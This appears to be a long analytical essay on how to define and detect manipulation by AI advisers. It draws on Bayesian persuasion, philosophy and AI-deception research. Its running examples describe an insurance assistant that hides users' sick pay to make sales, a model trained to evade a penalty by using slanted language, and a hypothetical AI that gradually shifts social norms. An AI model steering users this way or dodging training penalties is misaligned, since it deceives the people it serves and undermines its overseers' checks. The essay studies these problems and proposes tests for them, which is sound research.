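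The average also doesn't show which people a disclosure rule harms. Doval and Smolin (2021), in *Persuasion and Welfare*, look at how each type of person fares under a disclosure rule, and describe every combination of results that some rule could produce. In the insurance example there are two types, those whom the policy suits and those whom it doesn't. Under silence, their chances of deciding correctly are 0% and 100%. Under steering they are 100% and 57%, and under full disclosure both are 100%. On a graph of the two chances, these three rules are the corners of a triangle, and every other rule falls inside it or on its edges. Silence and steering lie at opposite ends of the edge where the average is 70%, so a regulator who looked only at the average could not tell them apart, even though steering leads some people with sick pay to buy a policy that doesn't suit them.

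Full disclosure is best for both types here because users decide for themselves, but it can hurt some of them if somebody else acts on the information. One of Doval and Smolin's examples is an online marketplace that tells a seller about its customers, 60% of whom tend to place a low value on the product and 40% a high value. If the seller can't tell customers apart, he sets a middling price, and the average gain is 0.2 for the low-value type and 0.6 for the high-value type. If he can identify everyone, he charges the high-value type so much that they gain nothing. But if the marketplace groups half of the high-value customers with the low-value ones, he offers that whole group the lowest price, and the average gains rise to 0.6 for the low-value type and 0.7 for the high-value type. An assistant that tells sellers about its users may therefore serve all its users best by being vague.

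Doval and Smolin also proved that the efficient rules, those that no other rule improves on for every type, are the ones a planner would choose after deciding how much weight to give each type. A rule can make every type strictly better off than silence only if a planner would want to disclose something whatever weights she used. The insurance example fails this condition, since the users whom the policy doesn't suit already decide correctly under silence. The best rule depends on the weights, which somebody has to choose because the mathematics doesn't determine them.

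### Adding a standard

One possible standard is that a disclosure rule should leave no type of user worse off than silence would. The steering assistant fails this standard, because users whom the policy doesn't suit fall from 100% correct decisions to 57%. Silence and full disclosure both pass. But honest advisers who know too little also fail. Suppose an assistant has seen only bank statements and knows nothing about employment contracts. It truthfully tells users whether their savings would last, 60 of them buy, and 30 of those have sick pay. Its messages and sales are identical to the steering assistant's, even though it told its users everything it knew.

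A better standard measures how far the assistant's rule falls short of the one that would serve the user best, given what the assistant knows. The assistant with only bank statements could not have raised correct decisions above 70%, so its shortfall is zero. The one that had read the contracts could have reached 100%, so its shortfall is 30 percentage points. By this standard, selective truth-telling can be a serious fault even when no message is false. Silence has the same 30-point shortfall, so this standard, like the informed baseline, does not settle when an assistant has a duty to speak.

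A company might try to meet the standard by never letting its assistant see employment contracts. Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework can handle this because it treats the choice of what to investigate as part of the disclosure rule, but a regulator would have to decide what a conscientious adviser would have looked up. The best rule for real people is also in some doubt. Jain, an economist, studies receivers who may misinterpret data, and finds that full disclosure can be worse for them than a coarser message and can even backfire. Forty pages of policy terms might reveal everything but confuse the user more than one honest sentence about her sick pay would. The standard should therefore compare users' decisions, not the quantity of information they receive, which requires evidence about how people read what the assistant gives them.

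### Whether chatbots fit the model

The model assumes that the assistant commits to its rule, that it shares the user's prior, and that the user knows the rule. In *Information Bargaining* (2025), commitment means that the sender chooses the rule before learning the state, tells the receiver what it is, and then follows it. The paper contrasts this with cheap talk, in which the receiver doesn't know the rule in advance and has to infer it from the sender's interests.

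Without commitment, an assistant that wants a sale whatever the facts can choose its words freely in each conversation, and it will always choose the words that sell. Little's paper shows that such a sender cannot persuade a rational receiver at all, so sales to Bayesian users fall from 60% to zero.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that cheap talk is the right model for AI advisers, because they speak after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a rule that outsiders have verified. The models tested in the paper, however, revealed far more than cheap-talk theory predicts. The paper's argument is right about a single conversation, but the company that runs an assistant trains it and writes its instructions before any particular user arrives, and the same system then talks to every user. Little considers commitment a stretch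 for most conversations between individuals and more plausible for durable institutions, such as a news organisation that gives its journalists standing guidance. A deployed assistant seems closer to the news organisation, with the company as the sender.

The company can still change the assistant overnight, and users can't check whether it follows its rule. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who commissions a report and then has some chance of influencing what it says. Raising that chance can help the receiver, and can make the sender's payoff drop suddenly. Such a drop occurs in the insurance example if, in some fraction of conversations, the assistant breaks its rule and signals "suitable" regardless of the facts. If the fraction is at most 3/7, the company can compensate by making the assistant more honest in the remaining conversations,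 and 60% of users still buy. Above 3/7, a "suitable" message convinces no one, even if the assistant is perfectly honest in the remaining conversations, and sales fall to zero.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that, under general conditions, a sender with verifiable evidence can do as well as one with full commitment. The sender privately runs as many tests as it can and shows the receiver whichever results it likes. The result holds even though the receiver doesn't know how many tests were run and may suspect that some results are missing.

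Verifiable evidence can also work against the assistant. Suppose the user knows that the assistant has read her contract and could show her the clause on sick pay. If she had no sick pay, the assistant would have told her, since that would help the sale, so she can take its silence as a sign that she is covered. Little describes how this reasoning forces a sender with verifiable information to reveal everything. Leaving out the sick pay works only on a user who doesn't know what the assistant has read, or who doesn't think about why it hasn't mentioned sick pay.

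The assumption of a shared prior matters because the 3/7 rule depends on the user's starting belief. A user who begins at 20% will reach only 37% after a "suitable" message, and won't buy. One who begins at 40% will reach 61%, so the assistant could mislead two-thirds of the users like her whom the policy doesn't suit, and they would still buy. If the policy suits only 30% of users like her, correct decisions among them fall to 53%, which is worse than if the assistant had said nothing. The guarantee that a Bayesian receiver never loses on average therefore holds only if her prior is right. An assistant that has talked with someone for months may be able to estimate both her prior and the probability at which she would buy, and adjust its rule accordingly.

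People also rarely know an assistant's disclosure rule. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies a receiver who must learn the rule over repeated rounds, and estimates how many rounds the sender needs to do about as well as it would if the receiver already knew the rule. Someone who asks every day which road is quickest will soon learn how far to trust the answer, but most people buy illness insurance only once or twice in their lives, which is too rarely to learn this from experience.

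The model is still a useful benchmark where its assumptions fail. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other form of communication with a rational receiver can get the sender a better result than their model allows. So if users in the insurance example are rational and have correct priors, sales can't exceed 60% and correct decisions can't fall below 70%. The assistant that falsely tells everyone the policy suits them breaks both limits. An auditor who saw its figures could conclude that users were mistaken about either their own chances or the assistant's behaviour. Kamenica and Gentzkow also remark that limited rationality may explain persuasion that systematically harms receivers. But the benchmark can't detect the steering assistant, because that assistant's results are exactly at both limits.

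### Persuasion by interpretation

An assistant can also persuade a user without controlling any facts, by interpreting facts she already knows. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives the example of an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who thinks the entrepreneur's chance of success has never changed, and who began with no idea what it was, will put the chance for the sixth start-up at 57%. The entrepreneur suggests that she changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups count. If the investor accepts this, his estimate rises to 80%.

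Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people accept an interpretation if it makes the known facts less surprising than their own interpretation does. The chance of two failures followed by three successes is 1.7% if the entrepreneur did not change and 8.3% if she did, so the investor accepts that she changed, even if she did not. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also assume that the investor does not allow for her having chosen her story after seeing the record. This is a strong assumption, but their main results hold when receivers are more sceptical of people who gain from persuading them.

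An interpretation has to fit the facts, which limits how far it can move someone. Suppose a broker wants to sell a client a fund that had high returns last year. The client thinks that only 20% of funds are good and that good funds are three times as likely as bad ones to have high returns, so he puts the chance that this fund is good at 43%. He will invest if that chance is at least 50%. If the broker claims that only good funds have high returns, the client won't believe him, because high returns would then be rarer than the client thinks they are. A more modest story, in which all good funds and about 19% of bad ones have high returns, fits as well as the client's own view and raises his estimate to 57%, so he invests.

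The highest belief an interpretation can produce is the prior divided by how likely the person thought the known fact was. In the insurance example, suppose half of users took sick leave last year, and that this has nothing to do with whether the policy suits them. The assistant tells those who took leave that past illness is a warning, and tells the rest that healthy people are the ones who never prepare. Either story can raise a user's probability that the policy suits them from 30% to as much as 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. Everybody buys, and only 30% decide correctly, as if the assistant had told them all the same lie. Their beliefs no longer average to the prior, because the assistant used two incompatible theories.

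Ispano examines a persuader who must commit to a single interpretation before the news arrives. The receiver's beliefs must then average to the prior again, so the assistant can no longer turn both facts into reasons to buy. This usually protects the receiver, but it can hurt her. If bad news is more common than good, the persuader may present the bad news as good, and must then present the good news as bad. The receiver acts on the bad news and ignores the good, whereas a persuader free to contradict himself would have let her act on the good news too. Aina studies a persuader who offers several interpretations in advance, without controlling or knowing what the receiver will see. An assistant usually knows the user's circumstances before it interprets them, so it can pick an interpretation to suit the facts.

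People could in principle think of better interpretations themselves, but checking an argument is much easier than finding one. Wojtowicz (2024) proves a version of this in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* He treats selecting facts and framing known facts as the same mathematical problem, and shows that no fast method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Twenty facts allow more than a million selections, and each fact can change what the others imply. But once somebody supplies a persuasive selection, the receiver can quickly confirm that it supports the conclusion. The proof concerns the worst case, and cherry-picking is often easy, but the result helps explain why a machine that can search through many arguments has an advantage over the person it is talking to.

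A second opinion may not help. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a false interpretation often beats the true one when the facts contain a lot of chance, because the true one attributes much of what happened to luck. They also extend Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example to include a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who interpret the same evidence for a juror. If all of the evidence is open to interpretation, the juror makes the decision she would have made without it. Two rival insurance assistants could similarly leave the user's decision unchanged, even if the facts should have changed her mind.

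Schwartzstein and Sunderam, in an *Online Appendix*, divide the effect of this kind of persuasion on the receiver into two parts. The information component is what she would gain by replacing her own interpretation with the true one. The framing component is what she then gains or loses by adopting the persuader's interpretation instead of the true one. A negative framing component is a promising sign of manipulation, because this division separates the harm an assistant does by slanting the facts from the help it gives in making sense of them. Measuring it requires knowing the true interpretation. An employment lawyer could settle what a sick-pay clause means, but nobody can say with the same authority how much of a fund's good year was due to skill.

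## Judging reasons, honesty and aims

A person can also manipulate someone without slanting the facts. In Lucrative Suicide, a case from *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), a man called Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James will inherit money when Jacques dies. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself.

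Suppose a philosophy lecturer had given Jacques the same arguments in good faith, with the same result. By the silence baseline, both speakers count as manipulative, since Jacques would have lived if they had said nothing. If there is no God, neither does by the informed baseline, because Jacques has only learned the truth and acted on it. But only James manipulated him, and the obvious difference is that James chose his arguments for their effect.

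This is the best argument for judging influence by how someone exercises it. The approach also bases the verdict on things the influencer controls, so a salesman who lies is still at fault even if the policy he sold happens to suit the customer. The drawback is that someone has to find out why the influencer chose those words, which is difficult even when the influencer is a person.

### Suitable reasons and honest testimony

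The political theorist Keith Dowding proposed conditions for persuasion in a democracy which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, forbid appeals to reasons the persuader does not accept or emotions he does not share. Taken strictly, this might stop a teetotaller from recommending a beer. A later account of manipulation in politics and public policy relaxes the idea into two conditions, and influence must meet both to count as free of manipulation:

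- Suitable Reasons: the influencer must himself regard the reasons he offers as supporting the claim or choice, even if he has other reasons against it.
- Testimonial Honesty: he must intend to give relevant and truthful information, and must not intend to hide information that bears on his intentions.

The reasons don't have to be good ones. A woman who urges a friend to get vaccinated because none of her vaccinated friends has caught COVID-19 is relying on poor evidence, but she isn't manipulating anyone if she finds it convincing. This is true even if she has a medical reason for not getting vaccinated herself.

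Lucrative Suicide fails the first condition. James thinks his arguments are good reasons to doubt God's existence, but he doesn't think they are good reasons for suicide, which is what he uses them to bring about. On this account, he meets the second condition because he believes what he says and considers it relevant. That seems generous, since he presumably says nothing about the inheritance. A seller who knowingly calls junk food nutritious when it isn't fails only the second condition, because nutrition would be a good reason to buy the food if the claim were true.

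Both conditions depend on what the influencer thinks, so they allow for ignorance. If an insurance assistant leaves out a user's sick pay, it manipulates her if it has read her employment contract, but not if it has never seen it. The account also covers the pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an online purchase. The tick works as a recommendation, so it is manipulative if the seller doesn't think the insurance is worth buying.

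An AI has no income to insure, so it is unclear what would make a reason suitable "for" the assistant. The account sensibly allows human advisers to argue from their client's values instead of their own. A financial adviser who thinks oil companies are the best investment can recommend something else to a client who cares about the climate. By the same reasoning, the assistant must offer only reasons it considers good ones for the user.

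### Good reasons used as tools

In another of Gorin's cases, a man plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months. Until then he earns her trust by giving her only sensible advice and sound arguments. But he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. She had good evidence for trusting him, but if she later read his diary, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her. An assistant that gave excellent free advice for months so that users would believe its eventual insurance pitch would be doing much the same. A reviewer who read only those months of conversations would find nothing wrong.

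The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gorin's later description of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". The man in the example would have given bad advice if that had been a better way to win her trust. The encyclopedia objects that the description doesn't specify which of the many kinds of reasons matters, such as moral reasons, prudential reasons or those that follow from a person's own beliefs.

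In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk turns a similar idea into two conditions. An influencer avoids manipulation if her method reveals reasons to the other person and she would have chosen a different method had it not. A method reveals reasons if it makes the other person more likely to act on good reasons because he recognises them. A picture or a display of emotion can do this, just as an argument can. The influencer doesn't have to care about the other person's goals. For example, a company can put up a poster describing a medicine's real benefits without caring about passers-by or manipulating them.

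The second of these conditions is also a counterfactual, but it concerns what the influencer would have done rather than what the user would have decided. Suppose an insurance company tells customers about their sick pay only because its trials showed that openness sells the most policies. The customers learn everything they need to know, but by Klenk's test the company is manipulating them. Although this sounds harsh, the company will stop mentioning sick pay if its next trial shows that doing so sells more policies, and its customers would have good reason to want to know that.

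Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, extends the view to software by replacing the influencer's intention with the system's function. The function of a "watch next" feature is to keep people watching, and it doesn't choose videos by whether they give the viewer any reason to watch. Klenk therefore counts it as manipulative without establishing what its designers intended. He acknowledges that the definition could cover too many generative AI systems. Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, for instance, which is not the same as showing people reasons.

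### Acting as if it wanted to change someone

Carroll and colleagues define an AI system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The system has an incentive when changing the person would increase its reward in training. If the assistant's training rewards sales, and users buy when they feel confident, the assistant has an incentive to make them confident. It may still not act on that incentive, perhaps because its training ended before it learned how.

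The words "as if" cover systems that behave manipulatively although nobody trained them to. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that is only a lookup table, with a stored response for every situation. If it covertly influences everyone who uses it, in many settings, they call it manipulative. If it covertly influences one person in one setting and behaves randomly everywhere else, they think it probably isn't manipulative, because the influence looks like an accident.

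Intention here requires only that an observer can understand the system's behaviour as planned. Covertness means that the person is unaware of the specific ways the system is trying to change her. The definition leaves out harm, partly because people disagree politically about which changes in belief are harmful.

The problem with "as if" is that any behaviour maximises some objective, such as one that awards a point for that exact behaviour and nothing for any other. Carroll and colleagues suggest considering only objectives that are much simpler than the behaviour they explain. "Sell insurance" would qualify, because those two words would account for thousands of varied conversations. They have no solution to a further problem, which is that an AI might not categorise mental states as people do. It could be influencing one that psychologists have no name for.

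Covertness is the weakest part of the definition, because nagging and guilt trips are seldom covert. Some philosophers reply that a manipulator hides his intentions even when his method is open, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither. A user may also know that her social media feed selects posts to make her angry, and get angry anyway. Covertness still matters in the insurance example. A user who reads that the assistant earns commission learns that it is trying to sell her something, but not that it has left out her sick pay. But covertness is hard to measure, because asking people whether a system tried to change their minds can prompt them to say yes.

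### Deception in a causal game

The AI researcher Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception more exactly using causal games, which are diagrams of who knows what, who decides what, and how each decision affects everyone's payoff. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only she knows which. She can defend or retreat. Her opponent sees what she does, and wants to attack only if she is weak. She gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending if she is strong or retreating if she is weak.

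Her best policy is always to defend, and her opponent's is to attack only if she retreats. A weak defender scores 2 by defending but would score 1 by retreating, because her opponent would then attack.

In this framework, an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would if it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. When a weak defender stands her ground, her opponent holds back. He would also have held back if he had seen that she was strong, but he would have attacked if he had seen that she was weak. He therefore falsely believes that she is strong.

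An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. A weak defender would prefer to retreat and score 3 if the opponent were certain not to attack, so when she defends, she must be doing it to prevent the attack. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. The weak defender meets all three conditions.

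This definition can distinguish between the two insurance assistants that send the same message, one after reading the user's employment contract and the other after reading only her bank statements. The user has sick pay, and either assistant's message leaves her falsely believing that the policy suits her. The first assistant deceived her. It knew that the policy didn't suit her and sent the message anyway, so it doesn't count as believing that the policy suits her. It also intended the sale, because it would have had no reason to prefer this message to a full account if the sale had been guaranteed. The second assistant, if it is honest, would have changed its advice had it learned about the sick pay, so it shares her mistake and has not deceived her.

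The definition of belief is crude, though. A homeowner who buys fire insurance acts as she would if she knew her house would burn down, and she wouldn't buy insurance if she knew it wouldn't. If buying insurance is the only decision in the game, the definition implies that she believes her house will burn down.

### Whether anyone can tell what a model believes

The designer of a causal game knows what each player can see and what it wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why it is much harder to know this about a language model. An observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. With an animal, researchers can usually assume that it wants food or safety, and infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, they are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals.

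A chatbot that only talks also gives observers few actions to judge it by. If a man says a safe is empty and then comes back at night to open it, his return shows he was lying. When a chatbot contradicts itself, an observer has only the two statements and no obvious way to tell which one it believes.

A model's apparent beliefs also change with its instructions. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying. In another test, the instructions cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asked whether they were safe. The model answered by describing its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a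 novel. A test that labelled this answer a lie might be measuring only Gemini's willingness to write fiction.

Deceptive behaviour can also be a reflex. A stick insect fools birds without planning to, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden without considering what its owner thinks. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to get around the penalty or simply acquired a habit, and the summaries alone don't show which.

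An insurance assistant could learn in the same way not to mention sick pay. This is a problem for Suitable Reasons and Testimonial Honesty, because there may be no fact about which reasons the assistant regards as good or what it intends to hide. Klenk's functional view works better here, because it requires only that the habit exists because it sells policies. Smith and colleagues suggest putting a model in closely related situations and observing how its behaviour changes, but say this requires careful study of what the model believes and how each context affects its beliefs.

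### An assistant with no stake in the answer

Developers could try to ensure that an assistant has no stake in what the user concludes, instead of trying to discover its aims. Sahbane and colleagues tested a method that does this by removing the sender's ability to influence the other player during training. It works well in the war game because a weak defender who can't affect her opponent's decision has no reason to bluff, so she retreats.

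They then tried a game that depends on one player influencing another. The first player sees a number that is 0, 1 or 2, and sends a signal to the second, who must guess the number. The first player normally earns points when the guess is right, but one time in ten she earns more if the guess is wrong in a particular way. When they removed the first player's influence, she had no way to earn points and the second player got no information, so neither learned anything. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises would be useless if it avoided all deliberate influence on what the student believes.

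Steven Byrnes objects to the no-stake proposal because good teaching requires the teacher to care whether the pupil understands. She notices when he is confused and tries a different explanation, which she would have no reason to do if she didn't care what he ended up believing. The best reply is that an assistant may aim for the user to understand the question she asked, but not at anything that happens later as a result. A biology teacher can work hard to make a pupil understand how vaccines work, as long as she doesn't choose her examples to influence how he will vote.

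This reply works for most questions. If a user asks whether an insurance policy suits her, the assistant can try to help her understand the answer without preferring that she buy it or not. It works less well when a user asks for help quitting smoking, because she wants the assistant to care about what she does next. But she chose that goal herself, so the assistant is pursuing her aim, not its own.

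Another option is to forbid deception but allow other kinds of influence. Sahbane and colleagues checked each new policy for deception during training and kept the last honest one whenever a new policy failed. In the guessing game, the first player learned the best honest policy. The method needs an honest policy to start from. It also checked every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

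The no-stake idea also has a counterfactual form that applies to an assistant with a stake. We can ask whether the assistant would select the same information if its goal were reversed. If the insurance assistant earned its commission whenever a user decided not to buy, an assistant that tells everyone all the relevant facts would carry on as before, but one that had been hiding users' sick pay would start to mention it. The test also distinguishes James from the philosophy lecturer, because James would keep his arguments to himself if he stood to inherit only when his cousin reached ninety.

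An assistant that earns commission can pass this test, provided that the commission doesn't affect what it tells people. This makes the test more practical than a ban on having any stake, since somebody has to pay for the assistant. But the tester must reverse the assistant's goal for what the user does with their understanding, not the goal of helping them understand. A teacher who wanted to confuse her pupils would choose different explanations, but this doesn't show that her normal lessons are manipulative. The test also needs a separate honesty requirement, because an assistant that repeated the same falsehood whichever way it was paid would pass. Testing a real model is also difficult because it may treat the reversed commission as fiction.

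### The rules developers give their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a test, the constitution says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Businesses that build products on Claude may not instruct it to manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency.

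The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on aims. They forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and their examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. This rule is close to the no-stake proposal, and its examples describe the hidden sick pay very well. But read literally, "of its own" does not cover the insurance example, where the agenda belongs to the company that earns the commission.

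The account of manipulation in politics and public policy has its own version of the disclosure test for judging how manipulative an undisclosed influence is. The influencer imagines telling the target truthfully what he is doing and why, and the more this would embarrass him, the more manipulative the influence. A cafeteria manager could comfortably explain that she puts healthy food at eye level because people tend to choose what they see there and she wants them to eat well. A supermarket manager might be more reluctant to explain that the store sells eye-level shelf space to the highest bidder. The insurance assistant would have to say that it left out the customer's sick pay because mentioning it would have made the customer less likely to buy.

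This test's obvious weakness is that it relies on shame. Some politicians will defend almost anything, and a model's training shapes what it will defend, so a company that trained an assistant to sell could also produce one that reported having nothing to hide. The same account suggests asking instead whether the target would feel manipulated if she knew all the facts. Researchers can put that question to real users, whose answers the company doesn't choose.

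## The case that no precise line exists

When users say whether they feel manipulated, they apply their own standards, which an assistant may have changed along with their decisions. A successfully brainwashed person, for example, is glad it happened. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that manipulation may have no precise definition, or at least none that would help anyone build a very capable AI safely.

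### Goals that can change

Developers often describe a good AI as one that helps people achieve their goals. But people's goals are underdetermined, meaning that nothing about a person now fixes what they will eventually want. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to keep a secure job or start a business. She has never settled how much security matters to her, and the conversation may settle it. One honest conversation could leave her a contented employee, and another a contented business owner. Neither result goes against her goals, because she had no firm goal on the matter. The assistant therefore can't choose between the conversations by asking which one helps her get what she wants.

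An imaginary AI that wants only paperclips has a definite goal, and it would guard that goal because there would be fewer paperclips if it came to want something else. People who object to manipulation are protecting something less definite, because they are still working out what they want and care how they do so. Byrnes therefore doubts that an AI could learn to respect people's goals by learning to guard its own.

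Max Harms, whose null-policy baseline penalises changes in a person's values, replied that facts often change her plans but not her values. A driver who hears that an accident has closed the road takes another route, but still wants to get home. Harms would let an AI tell someone that a shop is closed, but not tell her intense stories about the suffering of pigs to make her care more about them. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection to the baseline. The distinction between plans and values resolves many ordinary cases, including the insurance example, where the user wants the policy only if it suits her. But it doesn't separate good changes of values from bad ones, a weakness Harms had already admitted.

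### Free will and approval

Byrnes traces the everyday idea of manipulation to how we explain people's actions. Someone watching a man reach for his coffee can't predict exactly how his hand will move, but can predict that he will end up drinking. We explain this by saying that he wants the coffee. According to Byrnes, we then treat the wanting as if it had no causes of its own, and we picture ourselves the same way, as selves whose free choices begin chains of events. Evidence of an earlier cause seems to take some of that freedom away. A woman who learns that her empty stomach is releasing a hormone that makes her hungry may feel a little like a puppet.

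On this view, whether someone manipulated a person depends on whose will her action traces back to. If Bob lies to her about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the press back to Bob's will and no further. We assign blame in the same way when a man tricks someone into robbing a bank.

People's choices have earlier causes, including their genes, their upbringing and everything anyone has told them. If outside causes kept a choice from being a person's own, no one would ever have made a choice of their own. We therefore have to divide outside causes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the idea of an uncaused will gives us no way to do that.

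Byrnes thinks that people tend to label an influence by whether they approve of it, calling it "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. Approval also affects which desires feel like a person's own, since an unwelcome desire seems to push her from outside. Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People* would have sold fewer copies with "Manipulate" in the title. An AI that had learned to avoid "manipulation" might similarly keep influencing people and classify all of it as counsel.

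A concept can be useful even if it began with a mistake. Sailors could predict sunrise accurately while believing that the sun went round the earth. Byrnes accepts this, and uses the history of the idea of manipulation only to show that a precise definition might not exist. We can be confident that someone could define a sock, but he thinks we should have no such confidence about manipulation. His case therefore depends more on whether any proposed definition works than on where the idea came from.

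### The search for a "True Name"

Byrnes is looking for what the AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls a True Name, a definition that still captures a concept when a powerful system optimises hard against it. Most definitions only need to work for the cases people normally meet. Suppose a company trains an insurance assistant to sell, and penalises it for false statements. The assistant learns to sell by not mentioning the user's sick pay. The company then penalises that omission, and the assistant learns to bury the sick pay in a long paragraph about tax. Both rules penalise real kinds of manipulation, but the training rewards the assistant for finding kinds they don't cover.

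Science has sometimes given a rough everyday idea an exact definition, as it did with temperature, although an observer who could track every particle wouldn't need the concept. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, has tried to define agency in a similar way. He calls a thing an agent if an observer can predict the results of its behaviour better than the steps it will take. Byrnes accepts that this definition might be made exact, but it doesn't detect manipulation. If an AI brainwashed a man into wanting paperclips, and he then made ingenious plans to produce them, he would still be an agent by this definition.

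Other ways of drawing the line fail for different reasons. An AI that tried to have little impact would avoid giving good advice, because good advice can change a person's life as much as manipulation can. Game theory usually takes the players' goals as given, so it is of little use for analyzing attempts to change them. Byrnes also rejects the assistant with no stake in the conclusion, because he wants an AI to care whether people understand what it tells them.

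An AI could instead learn which conversations people consider good or bad, and imitate their judgement. This approach gives up on finding a True Name, and people's judgement can change. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants to increase pleasure and also wants to follow social norms. It might shift the norms so gradually that each step seemed acceptable at the time, until people approved of converting the universe into matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. He isn't sure this would happen, but he doesn't trust the desire to follow norms to prevent it.

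He also expects the idea of manipulation to matter less to an AI as it gets better at predicting people. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether she is respecting their choices. A NASA engineer may see the moon follow his car home, but the illusion is harmless because he ignores it when he calculates an orbit. An AI that predicts people accurately might likewise ignore the intuitive picture of free will when it makes plans, along with any rule against manipulation that depends on that picture.

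One commenter gave a reason to think a True Name exists. A general intelligence probably solves large problems by dividing them among its parts. If the parts kept rewriting one another's goals to advance their own, it would never get anything done, so a working system must have some way to prevent this. Byrnes replied that human minds don't have such separate parts. For example, a man drying a wet sweater before an evening out keeps the evening in mind, so he doesn't shrink the sweater in a hot dryer. Even if machines do divide problems among parts, each part gets its goal from a larger plan. People don't get their goals that way, so a rule that protects assigned goals might not help with goals that are still forming.

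### Clear cases and consent

Some commenters thought that Byrnes had made too much of the difficult cases. They said that there are also clear cases, and that people can agree in advance to influence that would otherwise be manipulation, as they do when they hire a therapist or a life coach. Another commenter pointed out that a fair number of clients later decide that their therapist or coach manipulated them. A client who consents is predicting that she will welcome the changes, but her consent doesn't allow the coach to do anything at all. Consent is more useful when it is specific. A smoker who asks an assistant to frighten her whenever she wants a cigarette has not agreed to let it frighten her into buying insurance.

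A related proposal is to tell a very capable AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulation, and to report any doubtful cases to her. For example, an AI that was fond of pink ponies would have to admit that it was making futures with ponies sound more attractive, and she could tell it to stop. A critic objected that an AI that really wanted ponies might influence her in ways she didn't recognise as manipulation, or discourage her from asking. The proposal's defender answered that an AI that wanted above all to follow her instructions wouldn't look for ways around them. That is probably right, but developers would first have to train an AI to want above all to follow instructions.

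Another reply describes deception without mentioning free will. One party tells another something false or only partly true, which predictably gives her false beliefs, and she acts on them in ways that serve the first party's preferences. This covers both the insurance assistant that lies and the one that hides a user's sick pay, if she ends up believing that she has no protection. At least one kind of manipulation therefore doesn't depend on a confused picture of the will. But this description takes the victim's preferences as given, so it leaves out the cases that worry Byrnes most. For example, an AI might turn someone into a paperclip enthusiast through a year of friendly, truthful conversation without giving her any false beliefs.

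### Legitimate changes of mind

Demski's proposal covers changes of preference. *Legitimate Deliberation* suggests asking whether a person would defer to the opinion that a process will give her. In a reply to Byrnes, Demski gives the example of heroin. Many people expect that they would enjoy it and want more, but they avoid it because they don't regard that change in their desires as legitimate. The person judges the change before it happens, so brainwashing can't pass the test simply because it leaves its victims content.

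The idea builds on the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1984. Let P₀ be a person's probabilities now and P₁ her probabilities at some later time. The principle states that, for any claim A and any number r,

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

If she learned only that she would later give A a probability of r, she should give it that probability now. Her posteriors must therefore average to her prior, as in information design. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs describes the principle as treating one's future self as an expert.

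A future self is not always an expert. Demski wouldn't rely on his self a year from now to tell him what he ate for lunch yesterday, or trust the opinions he will have when drunk. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that most of his critics' examples resembled the case of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Spohn (2023) treats it as well established that the principle holds only under restrictions. Demski finds these exceptions useful because they mark changes of mind that a person would not accept in advance.

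The formula doesn't detect an assistant that steers users by choosing what to reveal. The table applies it to the insurance example.

| What the assistant does | User's later probability that the policy suits her | Share of users with that probability whom it does suit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says nothing | 30% | 30% |
| Steers with the 3/7 rule | 50% or 0% | 50% or 0% |
| Reveals everything | 100% or 0% | 100% or 0% |
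| Tells everyone it suits them, and they believe it | 100% | 30% |

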